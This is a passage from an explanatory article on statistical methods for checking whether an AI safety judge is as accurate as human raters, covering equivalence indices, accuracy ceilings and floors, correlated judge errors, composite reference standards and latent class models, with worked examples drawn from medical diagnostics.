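A judge can also match the panel as a whole but fit some of its members badly. Four models passed on DICES with their best prompts, but only Gemma-3-12B, a small open model from Google, passed in each of the 13 demographic groups that Omar and colleagues tested. A good judge might fail one of 13 tests by chance, but the other three models all failed among Latinx raters, which makes chance a less likely explanation.

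### Would anyone notice the swap?

Radiologists have a similar way of deciding whether a new imaging test can replace an old one. Two radiologists often read the same scan differently. If a patient's result would vary no more with the new test than it already does between readers, the tests are interchangeable. Obuchowski and colleagues developed a measure of this called the individual equivalence index. Applied to an AI system and human readers, it is:

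index = average disagreement between the AI and a reader − average disagreement between two readers.

Disagreement can be measured as the squared difference between numerical ratings or, for yes-or-no labels, as the share of items on which two raters differ. An index of zero means that replacing a reader with the AI adds no disagreement, and a negative index means that it reduces disagreement.

Before collecting data, the researchers also choose an equivalence limit, the largest increase in disagreement they would accept. They conclude that the AI is interchangeable with the readers only if the whole confidence interval for the index is below the limit. In safety work, the limit should depend on how much harm the judge's extra errors could do.

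*Generalized Statistical Testing of Interchangeability in Performance Between an AI Segmentation Device* (Hu, Sahiner and colleagues at the FDA, 2026) adapts the index to programs that outline tumours or organs on scans. It measures disagreement by how little two outlines overlap or how far apart they are, which avoids having to merge the experts' outlines into one "correct" outline. In simulations with 2 to 9 readers and 100 to 500 images, the method wrongly found a difference about 5% of the time and usually detected real differences unless they were very small.

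But Hu and colleagues start by assuming that the program and the readers are similar, then look for evidence against this, and they state no equivalence limit. A study too small to find a difference could therefore be mistaken for proof that there is none. Suppose three people are each right about 80% of replies and a judge is right about 75%. Two people disagree on 32% of replies, and the judge disagrees with a person on 35%, so the index is 3 percentage points. The table shows the expected result for two study sizes if the evaluator accepts up to 5 percentage points of extra disagreement.

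| Replies | Index, with 95% interval | Looking for a difference | Using the limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 3 points (−2.7 to 8.7) | None found | Not shown to be interchangeable |
| 2,000 | 3 points (1.2 to 4.8) | Judge differs from people | Interchangeable |

The two approaches give opposite answers for the same judge. Without a limit, a company could make its judge look interchangeable by testing it on fewer replies.

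Some medical studies have this weakness. *Honest and Reliable Evaluation and Expert Equivalence Testing* (2025), a paper on detecting seizures in newborns, describes an earlier test that swaps an AI system in for each expert in turn. The system passes if the confidence interval for the change in agreement includes zero for at least one expert, so a wider interval makes it easier to pass. *Bayesian Uncertainty Quantification of Breast-Cancer Pathology AI Agreement* (2026), a paper on breast cancer images, is more careful. It compares two reading conditions without an equivalence margin, so it does not treat an interval that includes zero as evidence that the conditions are equivalent.

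### How many ratings to collect

All these methods need several ratings per item, so an evaluator with a fixed budget must choose between more items and more raters per item. In *Forest vs Tree*, Pandita, Korn and colleagues (2026) from Google Research and the Rochester Institute of Technology used real ratings to simulate cases where one model was better than another. They then looked for the cheapest combination of items and raters that could reliably detect the difference.

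*Building better AI benchmarks* (Korn and Welty, 2026) reports that, for every dataset, at least one way of scoring the models needed no more than 1,000 ratings in total. The combination of items and raters that needed the fewest ratings almost always had more than 10 raters per item, whereas most researchers use one to five. A benchmark could, for example, use 80 items with 12 raters each.

The best balance depends on how the evaluator scores the models. Korn and Welty advise spending the money on more items if the score is the match with a majority vote, and on more raters if the whole range of opinions matters. A little algebra shows why extra raters can be a poor buy. Suppose the score is an average of matches with individual raters. Let *A* be the variance between items and *B* the variance between raters of the same item. With *N* items and *K* raters per item, the variance of the score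 is

(*A* + *B*/*K*) / *N*.

With a fixed total of *T* ratings, *N* = *T*/*K*, and the variance becomes (*KA* + *B*) / *T*. The variance rises with *K*, so one rater per item gives the most precise score. But with only one rater, we can't measure how much people disagree about a particular reply, and we have no other rater to compare with the judge.

*Finding Replicable Human Evaluations via Stable Ranking Probability* (2024), an earlier study, also found that rating more items helped. Rankings of AI systems were more stable when each document had one rating than when half as many documents had two each. The study compared only one rating with two, so it does not contradict the finding about 10 or more raters for other kinds of score.

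The best number of raters can rise when a simulation tracks each person's rating habits across items instead of treating every rating as anonymous. *Improving Reproducibility in Evaluation through Multi-Level Annotator Modeling* (2026) reports an increase from 40 to 100 per item on DICES for one measure of error, and from 9 to 20 on a dataset of toxic comments.

These studies compare two models, so 1,000 ratings is only a starting point for comparing a judge with people, whose own scores are also uncertain. Rater equivalence also requires a minimum number of ratings per item. To test whether a judge performs as well as five people, an evaluator needs at least six, five from the people competing and one for scoring. If the judge beats the largest panel available, the evaluator can report only that it is equivalent to more than that many people.

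| Question | Method | What it needs |
|---|---|---|
| How many independent reviewers is the judge worth? | Rater equivalence | More ratings per item than the largest panel of interest, and a good way of combining them |
| Can the judge take one annotator's place, given its lower cost? | Alternative Annotator Test | At least three annotators who rate the same 50–100 items, and weighting if one label is rare |
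| The same, when different people rated different items | AltRA-Test | At least three ratings on each of about 100 items, and human agreement of 0.2 or more |
| Would swapping a person for the judge add too much disagreement? | Individual equivalence index | At least two people per item, and a limit chosen in advance |
| Does the judge beat the best reviewer, or a process with adjudication? | Direct comparison with that person or process | Separate people to do the scoring, and new items if the company picked the best reviewer by test score |
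| Is the judge right more often than people? | None of these on its own | True labels, or outside evidence that can stand in for them |

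## Work out what agreement proves about accuracy

A human panel scores 100% against its own labels, so no score on those labels can show that a judge is more accurate than the panel. Scoring against a second panel's labels creates the same problem, because nobody can then outscore the second panel.

The same labels may still show that a judge is more accurate than the panel's average member, who doesn't score 100%. That depends on whether the judge makes the same mistakes as people.

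### When agreeing more means being right more

Suppose each person is right on a share *p* of yes-or-no items and the judge is right on a share *q*. Suppose also that errors are conditionally independent, so that among items with the same true label, knowing that one rater is wrong doesn't help to predict whether another is. Two raters agree when both are right or both are wrong:

- agreement between two people = *p*² + (1 − *p*)²
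- agreement between judge and person = *pq* + (1 − *p*)(1 − *q*)

Subtracting the first line from the second and collecting terms gives

judge's lead in agreement = (2*p* − 1)(*q* − *p*).

If people are right more than half the time, 2*p* − 1 is positive. The judge then agrees with a person more often than two people agree with each other exactly when the judge is more accurate than they are.

The formula also gives the size of the judge's advantage. Two people who are each right on 80% of replies agree on 68%. If a judge agrees with a person on 71%, its lead in agreement is 3 points. Dividing that by 2 × 0.8 − 1 = 0.6 gives a lead in accuracy of 5 points, so the judge is right on 85%. The evaluator can find the 80% without true labels by solving *p*² + (1 − *p*)² = 0.68, which gives 0.8 or 0.2. The second solution would make people worse than a coin flip.

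The result also assumes that people are equally accurate on safe and unsafe replies. Suppose 20% of replies are unsafe. People flag 60% of the unsafe ones and pass 95% of the safe ones, while the judge gets 90% of each right. The judge is more accurate overall, at 90% compared with 88% for people. But it agrees with a person on only 80.4% of replies, while two people agree on 82.8%.

Applying the formula to each kind of reply shows why. On safe replies, 2*p* − 1 is 0.9, so the judge's extra false alarms count almost in full. On unsafe replies it is only 0.2, because people are close to guessing, so catching many more of them raises the judge's agreement only slightly. This bias is serious in safety work, where people often want a better judge to catch what they miss.

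### A ceiling for people and a floor for the judge

Xu, Walder and Xu (2023), in *Humanly Certifying Superhuman Classifiers*, replace independence with weaker assumptions. They use agreement figures to calculate the highest accuracy the average person could have and the lowest the judge could have. If the judge's lowest possible accuracy is above the average person's highest, they certify the judge as more accurate than the average person.

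The ceiling is

average human accuracy ≤ √(average agreement between pairs of people).

The upper bound on accuracy assumes that a person is at least as likely as usual to be right on an item when another person is right on it. This is plausible, since some items are easier for everyone. If each person is right on a fraction *p* of the items, then any two of them are both right on at least *p*² of the items. They agree whenever both are right, so their agreement rate is at least *p*², and *p* is at most the square root of that rate.

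The floor is

judge's accuracy ≥ judge's agreement with the panel label.

It assumes that when the panel label is wrong, the judge is at least as likely to give the right answer as any particular wrong one. On yes-or-no items, the judge must therefore correct at least half of the panel's mistakes to offset the ones it repeats, which raise its agreement but not its accuracy. In the earlier example of 100 outputs, the judge that repeated half of the human mistakes was exactly at the floor, while the one that repeated all ten was right on 80, ten below its supposed floor.

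With 68% agreement between people, the ceiling is √0.68, or 82.5%. If the majority vote of three people is right on 89.6% of replies, as in the earlier example, and the judge's errors are unrelated to theirs, a judge that is right on 95% of replies matches the majority on 85.6% and earns a certificate. A judge that is right on 90% matches the majority on only 81.7%. It doesn't earn a certificate even though it is ten points more accurate than the average person, so failing to earn one is weak evidence against a judge.

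Xu and colleagues prove the ceiling only if the average includes each person's perfect agreement with themselves. For three people, including it raises average agreement from 68% to 78.7% and the ceiling from 82.5% to 88.7%, so even the judge that is right on 95% of replies fails the test. In practice they use the lower figure, which they call an "empirically approximated" ceiling, because the two converge as the panel grows. The lower ceiling holds when people are equally accurate, but it can be too low when they aren't. If two people are always right and a third flips a coin, their average accuracy is 83.3%, which is above the lower ceiling of 81.6%.

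The table shows how accurate a judge must be to earn a certificate when each person is right on 80% of replies, all errors are independent, and there are enough replies that chance variation is negligible.

| People on the panel | Accuracy needed, lower ceiling | Accuracy needed, proved ceiling |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 91.0% | 98.9% |
| 5 | 86.7% | 91.0% |
| 9 | 83.8% | 86.0% |
| Very many | 82.5% | 82.5% |

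For a limited number of items, Xu and colleagues add margins for chance. Let *L* be the judge's observed agreement with the panel label, *A* the observed agreement between people, and *N* the number of items. The evaluator chooses two positive margins, *s* and *t*, that satisfy

*L* − *s* = √(*A* + *t*).

If both assumptions hold, the confidence that the judge is more accurate than the average person is at least

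1 − exp(−2*Ns*²) − exp(−2*Nt*²).

For the judge with 85.6% agreement, 1,000 replies give at most 15% confidence, even with the best choice of margins. Reaching 95% takes about 4,600 replies. These guarantees are deliberately cautious, but they show that a three-point gap on a few hundred items would not be enough to certify anything.

### What Xu and colleagues certified

They applied the method to published results from 2020 and earlier. One dataset asks whether sentences from film reviews are positive or negative, with either two or five possible labels. The other asks whether one sentence follows from another, as MNLI does. These are the results for the best model on each task:

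| Task | Lower ceiling | Proved ceiling | Model's agreement with panel label | Confidence, lower ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews, two labels | 93.9% | 96.0% | 97.1% | 62% |
| Film reviews, five labels | 66.0% | 79.0% | 59.1% | Not certified |
| Sentence pairs, three labels | 87.9% | 90.4% | 91.9% | 99.99% |

Xu and colleagues conclude that some models had already outperformed the average annotator. Their 99.99% confidence depends on the lower ceiling. Using the proved ceiling in the same formula lowers that to about 70%, and leaves no confidence in the result on film reviews.

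The assumption behind the floor is a bigger worry. To test it, Xu and colleagues asked ten people to name the most common colour or shape in each of 100 computer-generated images of coloured shapes. On images where the majority was wrong, their models were right between 58% and 100% of the time, so the assumption held. But those models had learned from generated images with known contents, so they had no human mistakes to copy. The models for film reviews and sentence pairs had learned from human labels. *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* (2025) warns that judges trained on human ratings inevitably inherit the biases in them.

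Xu and colleagues recommend collecting some true labels to check the assumptions. The sample has to include items where the judge and the panel agree. A team that reviews only the disagreements will find the panel mistakes that the judge corrected but miss the ones it repeated.

### Items that mislead people and the judge alike

Suppose 200 of 1,000 replies are misleading, for example because they give dangerous medical advice in a calm, professional tone. People judge 90% of the ordinary replies correctly but only 20% of the misleading ones. One AI judge is slightly more accurate than people on the ordinary replies but gets every misleading one wrong. Another is as accurate as people on the ordinary replies and gets most of the misleading ones right.

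| Rater | Right on 800 ordinary replies | Right on 200 misleading replies | Right overall | Agrees with a person |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A person | 90% | 20% | 76.0% | 79.2% |
| Judge that is always misled | 92% | 0% | 73.6% | 82.9% |
| Judge that is seldom misled | 90% | 90% | 90.0% | 70.8% |

The agreement figures rank the three in reverse order of accuracy. Within each kind of reply, the raters' errors are unrelated, so the formula for the judge's lead still holds. On misleading replies, people are right less than half the time, so 2*p* − 1 is negative (−0.6) and a judge's agreement with people falls as its accuracy rises. This raises agreement for the judge that is always misled and lowers it for the judge that is seldom misled.

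With enough replies, the always-misled judge would still earn a certificate of superiority, because it matches the majority vote of three people on 89.6% of replies, just above the lower ceiling of 89.0%. The floor requires a judge to be right at least half the time when the majority is wrong. This judge is right in only about 10% of those cases, but an evaluator can't see that without true labels.

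Adding people to the panel makes the false result look more secure, because a larger panel more consistently picks the wrong answer when replies are misleading. With nine people, the judge's agreement with the majority rises to 93.1%, while even the proved ceiling falls to 90.3%.

There is some evidence that people make errors that AI judges don't. In *Improving Labeling Consistency with Detailed Constitutional Definitions and AI-Driven Evaluation* (2026), people and three AI models labelled conversations from a safety benchmark using detailed definitions of each harm. The paper examines all 91 cases where the majority of people and the majority of models disagreed about a user's intent, and finds two systematic human mistakes. One was putting a conversation in a single category, such as financial harm, when it also met the definition of non-violent crime. A judge that applied the definitions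 correctly would have disagreed with people on such conversations. But the 91 cases could not include mistakes that people and models shared, because the two groups disagreed on all of them.

### AI judges repeat one another's mistakes

A safety team might try to avoid human errors by checking its judge against several other AI judges, but this works only if the judges' mistakes are reasonably independent. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) tested nine models from seven families on 1,000 sentence pairs, with each pair labelled by 100 people. Kohli counted a model's answer as an error if it differed from the majority label.

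The average correlation between two judges' errors was 0.39, which makes the nine judges equivalent to about 2.2 independent ones. All nine were wrong on 51 pairs, although independent errors would have produced fewer than one such case. They were unanimous on 319 pairs, and 9.1% of those unanimous answers were wrong.

Voting therefore helped very little. The nine judges' majority was right on 72.0% of the pairs, and the best single judge was right on 71.8%. Kohli estimates that a majority vote of independent judges with the same individual error rates would have been right on about 94%. Choosing models from different companies didn't prevent correlated errors, since the highest correlation was between Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Asking the judges to reason step by step made their errors slightly more alike.

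Many of the sentence pairs were ambiguous, so some of the "errors" may be defensible answers. However, Kohli found a similar result on RewardBench, a benchmark with fixed correct answers about which of two replies is better, where the nine judges were equivalent to about two independent votes. By the same measure, Kohli estimates that ten people labelling the sentence pairs and similar items were equivalent to 4.0–5.8 independent votes. People's errors also overlapped, but less than the models' errors.

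Errors overlapped even more among three of the most accurate judges that Hossain and colleagues tested, GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5. On 300 pairs of replies from a safety dataset, their errors correlated at 0.60, so the three were equivalent to about 1.4 independent judges. Their majority vote was right on 68% of the pairs, while the average judge was right on 71%.

A different kind of model may not help either. In *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges*, Rao and Callison-Burch (2026) compared ordinary language-model judges with Jev, a model that returns only probabilities for a fixed set of answers. They expected the difference in design to produce different errors. But where Jev was most confidently wrong, the language models gave the same answer 96% of the time, while independent errors would have matched 50% of the time. Some of this agreement may come from a shared standard,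 because Jev and all the language models gave lower scores than people did on most of the rating tasks.

These studies mostly count an error when a judge disagrees with the human labels, so they can't measure mistakes that judges share with people. They also show that when a second AI judge agrees with the first, that adds little evidence that the first is right. In *Chain of Risk*, Claude-4.5-Haiku and Gemini-Flash-3 agreed with each other about as well as they agreed with people, but they could still have made the same mistakes.

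*CulturalRiddles* (2026), a benchmark of riddles from many cultures, found such a blind spot in judges that looked as good as people by the usual measure. Their agreement with human graders was close to that between two people, with a kappa of about 0.8. Yet each judge rejected 25–29% of answers that were valid but different from the expected one, compared with about 5% of answers that people had simply marked correct. The judges shared about two-thirds of their errors, so using one to check the other would have missed most of them.

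### Consistency or accuracy?

A judge that agrees with people unusually well may be more accurate than they are, or it may have learned a simplified version of what they usually say. Han, Titericz and colleagues (2025), in *Judge's Verdict*, encountered this problem when they tested 54 models at NVIDIA. The models and three trained people compared 1,994 AI-written answers with reference answers and scored each answer as wrong, partly right or right.

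Han and colleagues calculated each model's average kappa with the three people, and labelled a model "super-consistent" if that average was more than one standard deviation above the average kappa among people. Mixtral-8x22B, Llama-3-70B, Gemma-3-27B and Bagel-34B qualified. Han and colleagues say their benchmark can't settle whether these models capture a truth that individuals miss or ignore subtleties that make people disagree for good reasons.

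The label also makes the lead seem larger than it is. The four models' kappas were 0.804–0.813, compared with 0.801 for people. With three people, there are only three pairs from which to estimate a standard deviation. Even if all errors were independent, a lead this small would imply only a slight advantage in accuracy.

The rest of the ranking is another reason for caution. GPT-5-chat's kappa was 0.720, well below that of Llama-3-70B, a much older and generally weaker model. GPT-5-chat may have been too strict, or it may have detected faults that people missed, and we can't tell which from kappa. Han and colleagues suggest testing the super-consistent models on artificial examples with unambiguous correct answers. This would show whether those models are also accurate on clear cases, but checking their accuracy on disputed cases would require outside evidence.

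### A larger panel can reverse the order of two judges

Resnick and colleagues use counterexamples to prove that a larger panel can rank two judges wrongly. We can restate one of them as a comparison of two safety judges. There are three kinds of reply, and the true label for each is the one most people would choose.

| Kind of reply | Share of replies | People who say "unsafe" | True label | Judge A right | Judge B right |
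|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clearly unsafe | 20% | 96% | Unsafe | 90% | 60% |
| Fairly clearly safe | 40% | 10% | Safe | 60% | 80% |
| Disputed | 40% | 54% | Unsafe | 80% | 50% |

Judge A is much more accurate than judge B overall. It scores slightly higher against a single person's labels, but judge B scores higher against the majority vote of three people.

| Scored against | Judge A | Judge B |
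|---|---|---|
| True labels | 74.0% | 64.0% |
| One person | 61.52% | 61.44% |
| Majority of three people | 63.14% | 63.31% |

The formula for agreement explains the reversal. An advantage in accuracy counts in proportion to 2*p* − 1, where *p* is now the chance that the label used for scoring is right. On the fairly clear safe replies, pooling three people's labels raises *p* from 90% to 97%, so judge B's advantage there counts for more. On the disputed replies, pooling raises *p* only from 54% to 56%, so judge A's advantage still counts for very little. A majority of five would also put B ahead, but a majority of seven would restore the correct order.

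Resnick and colleagues acknowledge that the differences in their counterexamples are small. An evaluator with a few thousand replies would call 63.14% and 63.31% a tie. In another counterexample, which scores judges' probabilities instead of yes-or-no answers, the order reverses only when one judge's accuracy on unsafe items is between about 95.9% and 96.1%.

The false tie is a more practical concern than the reversal. Judge A is right on ten more replies in every hundred, but scoring against one person or three hides almost all of that difference. The hidden advantage is on disputed replies, where even a three-person majority is wrong 44% of the time. A safety team could recruit many more people for those replies, but this would help only if most people are right about them. If most people are wrong, the larger panel will favour the worse judge. Latent class models are designed to estimate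 each rater's accuracy without assuming the majority is right, but they require assumptions about shared errors.

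## Estimate accuracy without true labels

A safety team with no true labels can still estimate its judge's accuracy if it makes assumptions about how the judge and people make errors. Medical researchers have evaluated diagnostic tests this way for decades. *Diagnostic test evaluation methodology* (Umemneku Chikere, Wilson and colleagues, 2019) reviews 209 articles on evaluating a test without a perfect standard. The table lists the main methods by what they require, with the human panel in place of the older test and the AI judge in place of the new one.

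| What the evaluator has | Method |
|---|---|
| True labels for some of the items | Estimate accuracy from those items, adjusting for how the team chose them |
| The panel's sensitivity and specificity, from earlier research | Correct the judge's score for the panel's known error rates |
| Several other imperfect checks on every item | Combine the checks by a fixed rule into a composite standard |
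| Labels from several raters of unknown accuracy, usually three or more | Fit a latent class model |

### Correcting for the panel's known error rates

If an earlier study has measured how often the panel is wrong, an evaluator can remove the effect of those mistakes from the judge's score. Staquet and colleagues published a widely used formula for this in 1981. It uses five numbers:

- *N* = items that both the judge and the panel labelled
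- *e* = items the panel flags
- *g* = items the judge flags
- *b* = items the judge flags and the panel passes
- *s* = the panel's specificity

judge's sensitivity = (*gs* − *b*) / (*e* − *N*(1 − *s*)).

To see why this works, suppose the judge flags *X* truly unsafe items and *Y* truly safe ones, so *g* = *X* + *Y*. Let *r* be the panel's sensitivity. If the judge's and the panel's errors are conditionally independent, the panel passes its usual share of each group, so *b* = *X*(1 − *r*) + *Ys*. The numerator then simplifies to *X*(*r* + *s* − 1). Likewise, the denominator is the number of truly unsafe items times (*r* + *s* − 1). Canceling that factor leaves the share of truly unsafe items that the judge flags. A matching formula gives the judge's specificity.

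Umemneku Chikere, Wilson and colleagues (2021), in *Comparative diagnostic accuracy studies with an imperfect reference standard*, describe a study that compared a cell test for precancerous changes with a biopsy in 261 patients. The test and the biopsy each flagged 62 patients, but only 40 patients were flagged by both, so the test's sensitivity measured against the biopsy was 65%. Earlier research had put the biopsy's own sensitivity at 74% and its specificity at 91%. Using those figures, a formula that corrects for the biopsy's errors raised the estimate of the test's sensitivity to 89%.

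That result depends heavily on the 91%. If the biopsy's specificity were 95%, the same formula would give 75%. The biopsy figures also came from a study of cervical disease, while these patients had anal biopsies. A safety team that borrowed its panel's error rates from another dataset would take the same risk, because people who spot insults well may still miss bad medical advice.

In simulations, Umemneku Chikere and colleagues found that the formula worked even when the new test was better than the old one, as long as errors were independent and there were more than about 200 patients. It sometimes gave impossible estimates when fewer than 10% or more than 90% of patients had the condition. For two devices that detect tooth decay, the corrected sensitivities were 104% and 109% in a sample where about 5% of teeth had decay. The same problem could arise when testing an AI judge, because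 unsafe outputs often make up less than 5% of a sample.

The formula also failed when the two tests shared errors. In the FDA's example of 220 cases, the panel's true sensitivity is 40 out of 51 and its true specificity is 165 out of 169. An evaluator who knew both figures exactly would use the formula to calculate a sensitivity of 100.4% for the judge. The uncorrected figure was 90.9% and the true value is 86.3%, so the correction makes the estimate worse. The judge and the panel miss the same 6 of the 51 unsafe items, although independent errors would have produced only one or two such cases.

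Two recent papers on AI judges use such corrections but make different assumptions about the accuracy of human labels. *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy* (2026) corrects a judge's measured error rates for known human error, assuming conditional independence, and notes that uncertainty about the human error rates carries over into the corrected rates. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) treats human labels as true and uses them to correct for the judge's errors when estimating another system's performance. This is a sensible way to report a system's score, but it cannot show that a judge is more accurate than people.

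### Why more checks can make a composite standard worse

When nobody knows the panel's error rates, a team could combine several imperfect checks into one standard. For example, it could call a reply unsafe if a policy specialist, a keyword filter or a second group of reviewers flags it. Medical researchers call this a composite reference standard. *Value of composite reference standards in diagnostic research* (Naaktgeboren, Bertens and colleagues, 2013) describes a study of trichomoniasis, an infection that the traditional laboratory culture probably misses in some patients. The researchers counted a patient as infected if either the culture or a microscope examination was positive.

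The rule for combining tests must be fixed in advance and must exclude the new test, which would otherwise be judged partly against its own results. This makes the composite's results easy to reproduce, but not necessarily accurate. *Concerns about composite reference standards in diagnostic research* (Dendukuri et al., 2018) shows that adding tests to a composite can make it less accurate. Under an "any positive" rule, each extra test finds fewer new cases because fewer remain, but it keeps adding false positives.

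Suppose 100 of 1,000 replies are unsafe. Each check flags 80% of the unsafe replies and 5% of the safe ones, and the checks make mistakes independently. A reply is labeled unsafe if any check flags it.

| Checks | Unsafe replies flagged | Safe replies flagged | Composite is right | Composite's flags that a perfect judge matches |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 80 | 45 | 93.5% | 64% |
| 2 | 96 | 88 | 90.8% | 52% |
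| 3 | 99 | 128 | 87.1% | 44% |
| 5 | 100 | 204 | 79.6% | 33% |

With five checks, a judge that is always right appears to miss two-thirds of the unsafe replies. An "all positive" rule instead makes the composite miss unsafe replies, since three checks would all flag only 51 of the 100. If the rule required at least two of the three checks to flag a reply, the composite would be right 98.3% of the time, so the choice of rule can matter more than the number of checks.

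The overall label in the DICES data is also positive if the answer to any question is positive, so each extra question gives a careless rater another chance to flag a harmless reply.

*Bias due to composite reference standards in diagnostic accuracy studies* (Schiller, van Smeden and colleagues, 2015) concludes that an "any positive" composite is guaranteed to improve on a single test only if every component has perfect specificity and the composite's errors are independent of the new test's. A composite built from other AI judges would probably fail the second condition. If it made the same mistakes as the judge under test, it would overstate that judge's accuracy. Dendukuri and colleagues recommend latent class models instead, because these account for how accurate each test is and how far the tests' errors overlap.

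### How latent class models work

A latent class is a category that nobody observes directly, here "truly unsafe" or "truly safe". A latent class model estimates each rater's accuracy by finding the error rates that best explain the pattern of labels. Bounds calculated from agreement rates only narrow the range of possible accuracies.

Dawid and Skene published the best-known version in 1979, for estimating the error rates of several observers. It works in steps:

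1. Start with a rough probability that each reply is unsafe, such as the share of raters who flagged it.
2. Use those probabilities to estimate each rater's sensitivity and specificity.
3. Recalculate the probability for each reply, giving more weight to the raters who now look more accurate.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the numbers stop changing.

Estimating accuracy without true labels requires at least as many observed quantities as unknowns. Three raters who each say "safe" or "unsafe" can produce eight patterns of labels. The total number of replies is fixed, so the counts for seven patterns determine the eighth. That leaves seven observed quantities, just enough to estimate the seven unknowns, which are the share of replies that are unsafe and each rater's sensitivity and specificity.

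Two raters produce only three independent counts, which are too few to estimate five unknowns. In 1980, Hui and Walter showed that two raters can be enough if they label two sets of items with different shares of positives. As Lewis and Torgerson (2012) explain in *A tutorial in estimating the prevalence of disease in humans and animals*, this gives six observed quantities for six unknowns, because each set has its own share of positives but the raters' error rates stay the same. A safety team could use ordinary conversations as one set and attempts to provoke harmful replies as the other. However, the judge and the reviewers would have to be as good at spotting unsafe replies in one set as in the other, which seems unlikely. The method also works poorly if the two sets have similar shares of positives.

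### A worked example

Suppose half of 1,000 replies are unsafe. Two people each label 80% of the replies correctly, and an AI judge labels 90% correctly. Each of the three is as accurate on safe replies as on unsafe ones, and their errors are independent. An evaluator sees only the labels these three assign.

Each rater flags half of the replies, so if their labels were independent, any two raters would have 25% of the replies flagged in common. The two people have 34% in common, and the judge has 37% in common with each person. Subtracting 25% gives the covariances of the labels, which are 0.09 between the two people and 0.12 between the judge and each person.

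Let *J* be a rater's sensitivity plus specificity minus 1. This equals the share of unsafe replies the rater flags minus the share of safe replies the rater flags, so a rater who guesses has a *J* of 0 and a perfect rater has a *J* of 1. Let *p* be the share of replies that are unsafe. Under conditional independence,

covariance of two raters = *p*(1 − *p*) × *J*₁ × *J*₂.

The labels are correlated only because both depend on whether the reply is unsafe. The true label has variance *p*(1 − *p*), and each *J* measures how strongly a rater's labels follow the true label.

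Here *p*(1 − *p*) is 0.25. For the two people, 0.09 = 0.25 × *J*², so each person's *J* is 0.6. For the judge and a person, 0.12 = 0.25 × 0.6 × *J*, so the judge's *J* is 0.8. When sensitivity and specificity are equal, accuracy is (1 + *J*)/2. That gives 80% for each person and 90% for the judge, and both estimates are correct.

To keep the arithmetic short, this calculation assumes that *p* is 0.5 and that sensitivity equals specificity. A full latent class model instead estimates *p* and each rater's sensitivity and specificity from seven quantities: the three covariances, how often each of the three raters flags a reply, and how often all three flag the same one.

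Under the model, the majority can be wrong about a particular reply. If only the judge flags a reply, the estimated chance that it is unsafe is 36%, so the two people are more likely to be correct. If the judge were right 95% of the time, that chance would be 54%, enough to favor the judge's verdict over theirs.

The model needs an added assumption to identify which class is which. It fits the raters' labels equally well if we swap "safe" and "unsafe" and turn every accurate rater into an inaccurate one. *Use of latent class models to accommodate inter-laboratory variation* describes such solutions as mirror images and recommends choosing the more plausible one. *Can We Trust This Evaluation?* (2026), which applies the Dawid–Skene model to AI judges, chooses the one that better matches the judges' majority votes. Both approaches assume that the raters are better than chance overall. If a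 set of replies misled most of the raters, the model would swap the labels and give the highest accuracy estimates to the raters who were wrong most often.

### What shared errors do to the estimate

The model estimated the judge's accuracy correctly because the errors in the example were independent. The table shows how the estimate changes when errors are correlated. In every row, each person judges 80% of the 1,000 replies correctly.

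| What is true | All three agree | Judge disagrees with both people | One person disagrees with the other two | Estimated accuracy of judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Judge 90% right, independent errors | 580 | 100 | 320 | 90% |
| Judge 90% right, people share errors | 610 | 130 | 260 | 85% |
| Judge 90% right, judge shares people's errors | 610 | 70 | 320 | 95% |
| Judge 95% right, independent errors | 610 | 70 | 320 | 95% |

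In the second row, the two people are both wrong about 70 replies, rather than the 40 expected if their errors were independent. This adds 0.03 to their covariance. The judge is right about many of those replies, but both people disagree with it, so the model lowers its estimate of the judge's accuracy and raises its estimate of the people's. All three estimates come out at about 85%, so they don't show the judge's ten-point lead.

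In the third row, the judge and each person are both wrong about 35 replies instead of 20, which adds 0.015 to the covariance of each judge-person pair. These extra shared errors make the judge agree with people more often, which raises the model's estimate of the judge's accuracy. Solving 0.135 = 0.25 × 0.6 × *J* gives *J* = 0.9, or an estimated accuracy of 95%.

This is the more likely problem for an AI judge that may have learned people's mistakes from human labels in its training or prompt. With the same extra covariance, a judge that was right 80% of the time, no better than the people, would get an estimated accuracy of 85%. A team could then conclude that its judge outperformed people when it had only learned to copy them.

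The last two rows have the same counts, so no statistical test on these labels could distinguish a judge that is 95% accurate from one that is 90% accurate and copies some human errors, even with a million replies.

### Two methods, one set of norovirus tests

Fisman, Greer and colleagues (2009), in *Of gastro and the gold standard*, used both a latent class model and a composite standard to evaluate three tests for norovirus, a common cause of stomach illness. There was no perfect standard because laboratories could not grow the virus in culture. PCR, which looks for the virus's genetic material, was positive on 95 of 189 stool specimens from outbreaks in Ontario. An immunoassay, which uses antibodies to detect the virus, was positive on 74, and electron microscopy, which looks for virus particles, was positive on 14.

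Their composite standard counted a specimen as positive if microscopy was positive, or if PCR and the immunoassay both were.

| Test | Sensitivity, latent class model | Sensitivity, composite | Specificity, latent class model | Specificity, composite |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PCR | 100% | 100% | 86% | 78% |
| Immunoassay | 86% | 97% | 93% | 96% |
| Electron microscopy | 18% | 20% | 100% | 100% |

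Both methods show that microscopy misses most cases, and Fisman and colleagues take the similarity of the estimates as support for each method. That support is weaker than it seems, because they built the composite from the tests they were evaluating, which made some of the results certain in advance. For example, microscopy could not have a false positive, because a positive result made the specimen positive by definition.

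The composite also overstates the immunoassay's sensitivity. If PCR finds the virus and the immunoassay misses it, the composite classifies the specimen as negative unless microscopy is positive. Most of the immunoassay's misses are therefore not counted as misses, which may explain why the immunoassay's sensitivity is 97% by the composite and 86% by the latent class model.

The most interesting result for AI judges is PCR's specificity. PCR was often positive when the other two tests were negative, and the latent class model classified many of these results as false positives. Fisman and colleagues give a good reason to accept this classification. Genetic material from the virus can remain in stool for up to six months after an infection, so PCR may detect a past infection. But the same pattern could appear if PCR were finding real infections that the other tests missed. Similarly, an AI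 judge that detected a danger no human rater could see would disagree with all of the raters, and a latent class model that assumed independence would count its correct warnings as errors.

The statistical classes may not be the ones the evaluator has in mind. Lewis and Torgerson warn that researchers can fit these models without defining the disease, but that the results will then have no biological meaning. If many raters flag replies because the user said something hateful, as some did in DICES, the model may sort the replies by how hateful the user was. For matters of opinion, the model will still produce an "accuracy" for each rater, although there is no true label.

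### Reporting a range instead of one estimate
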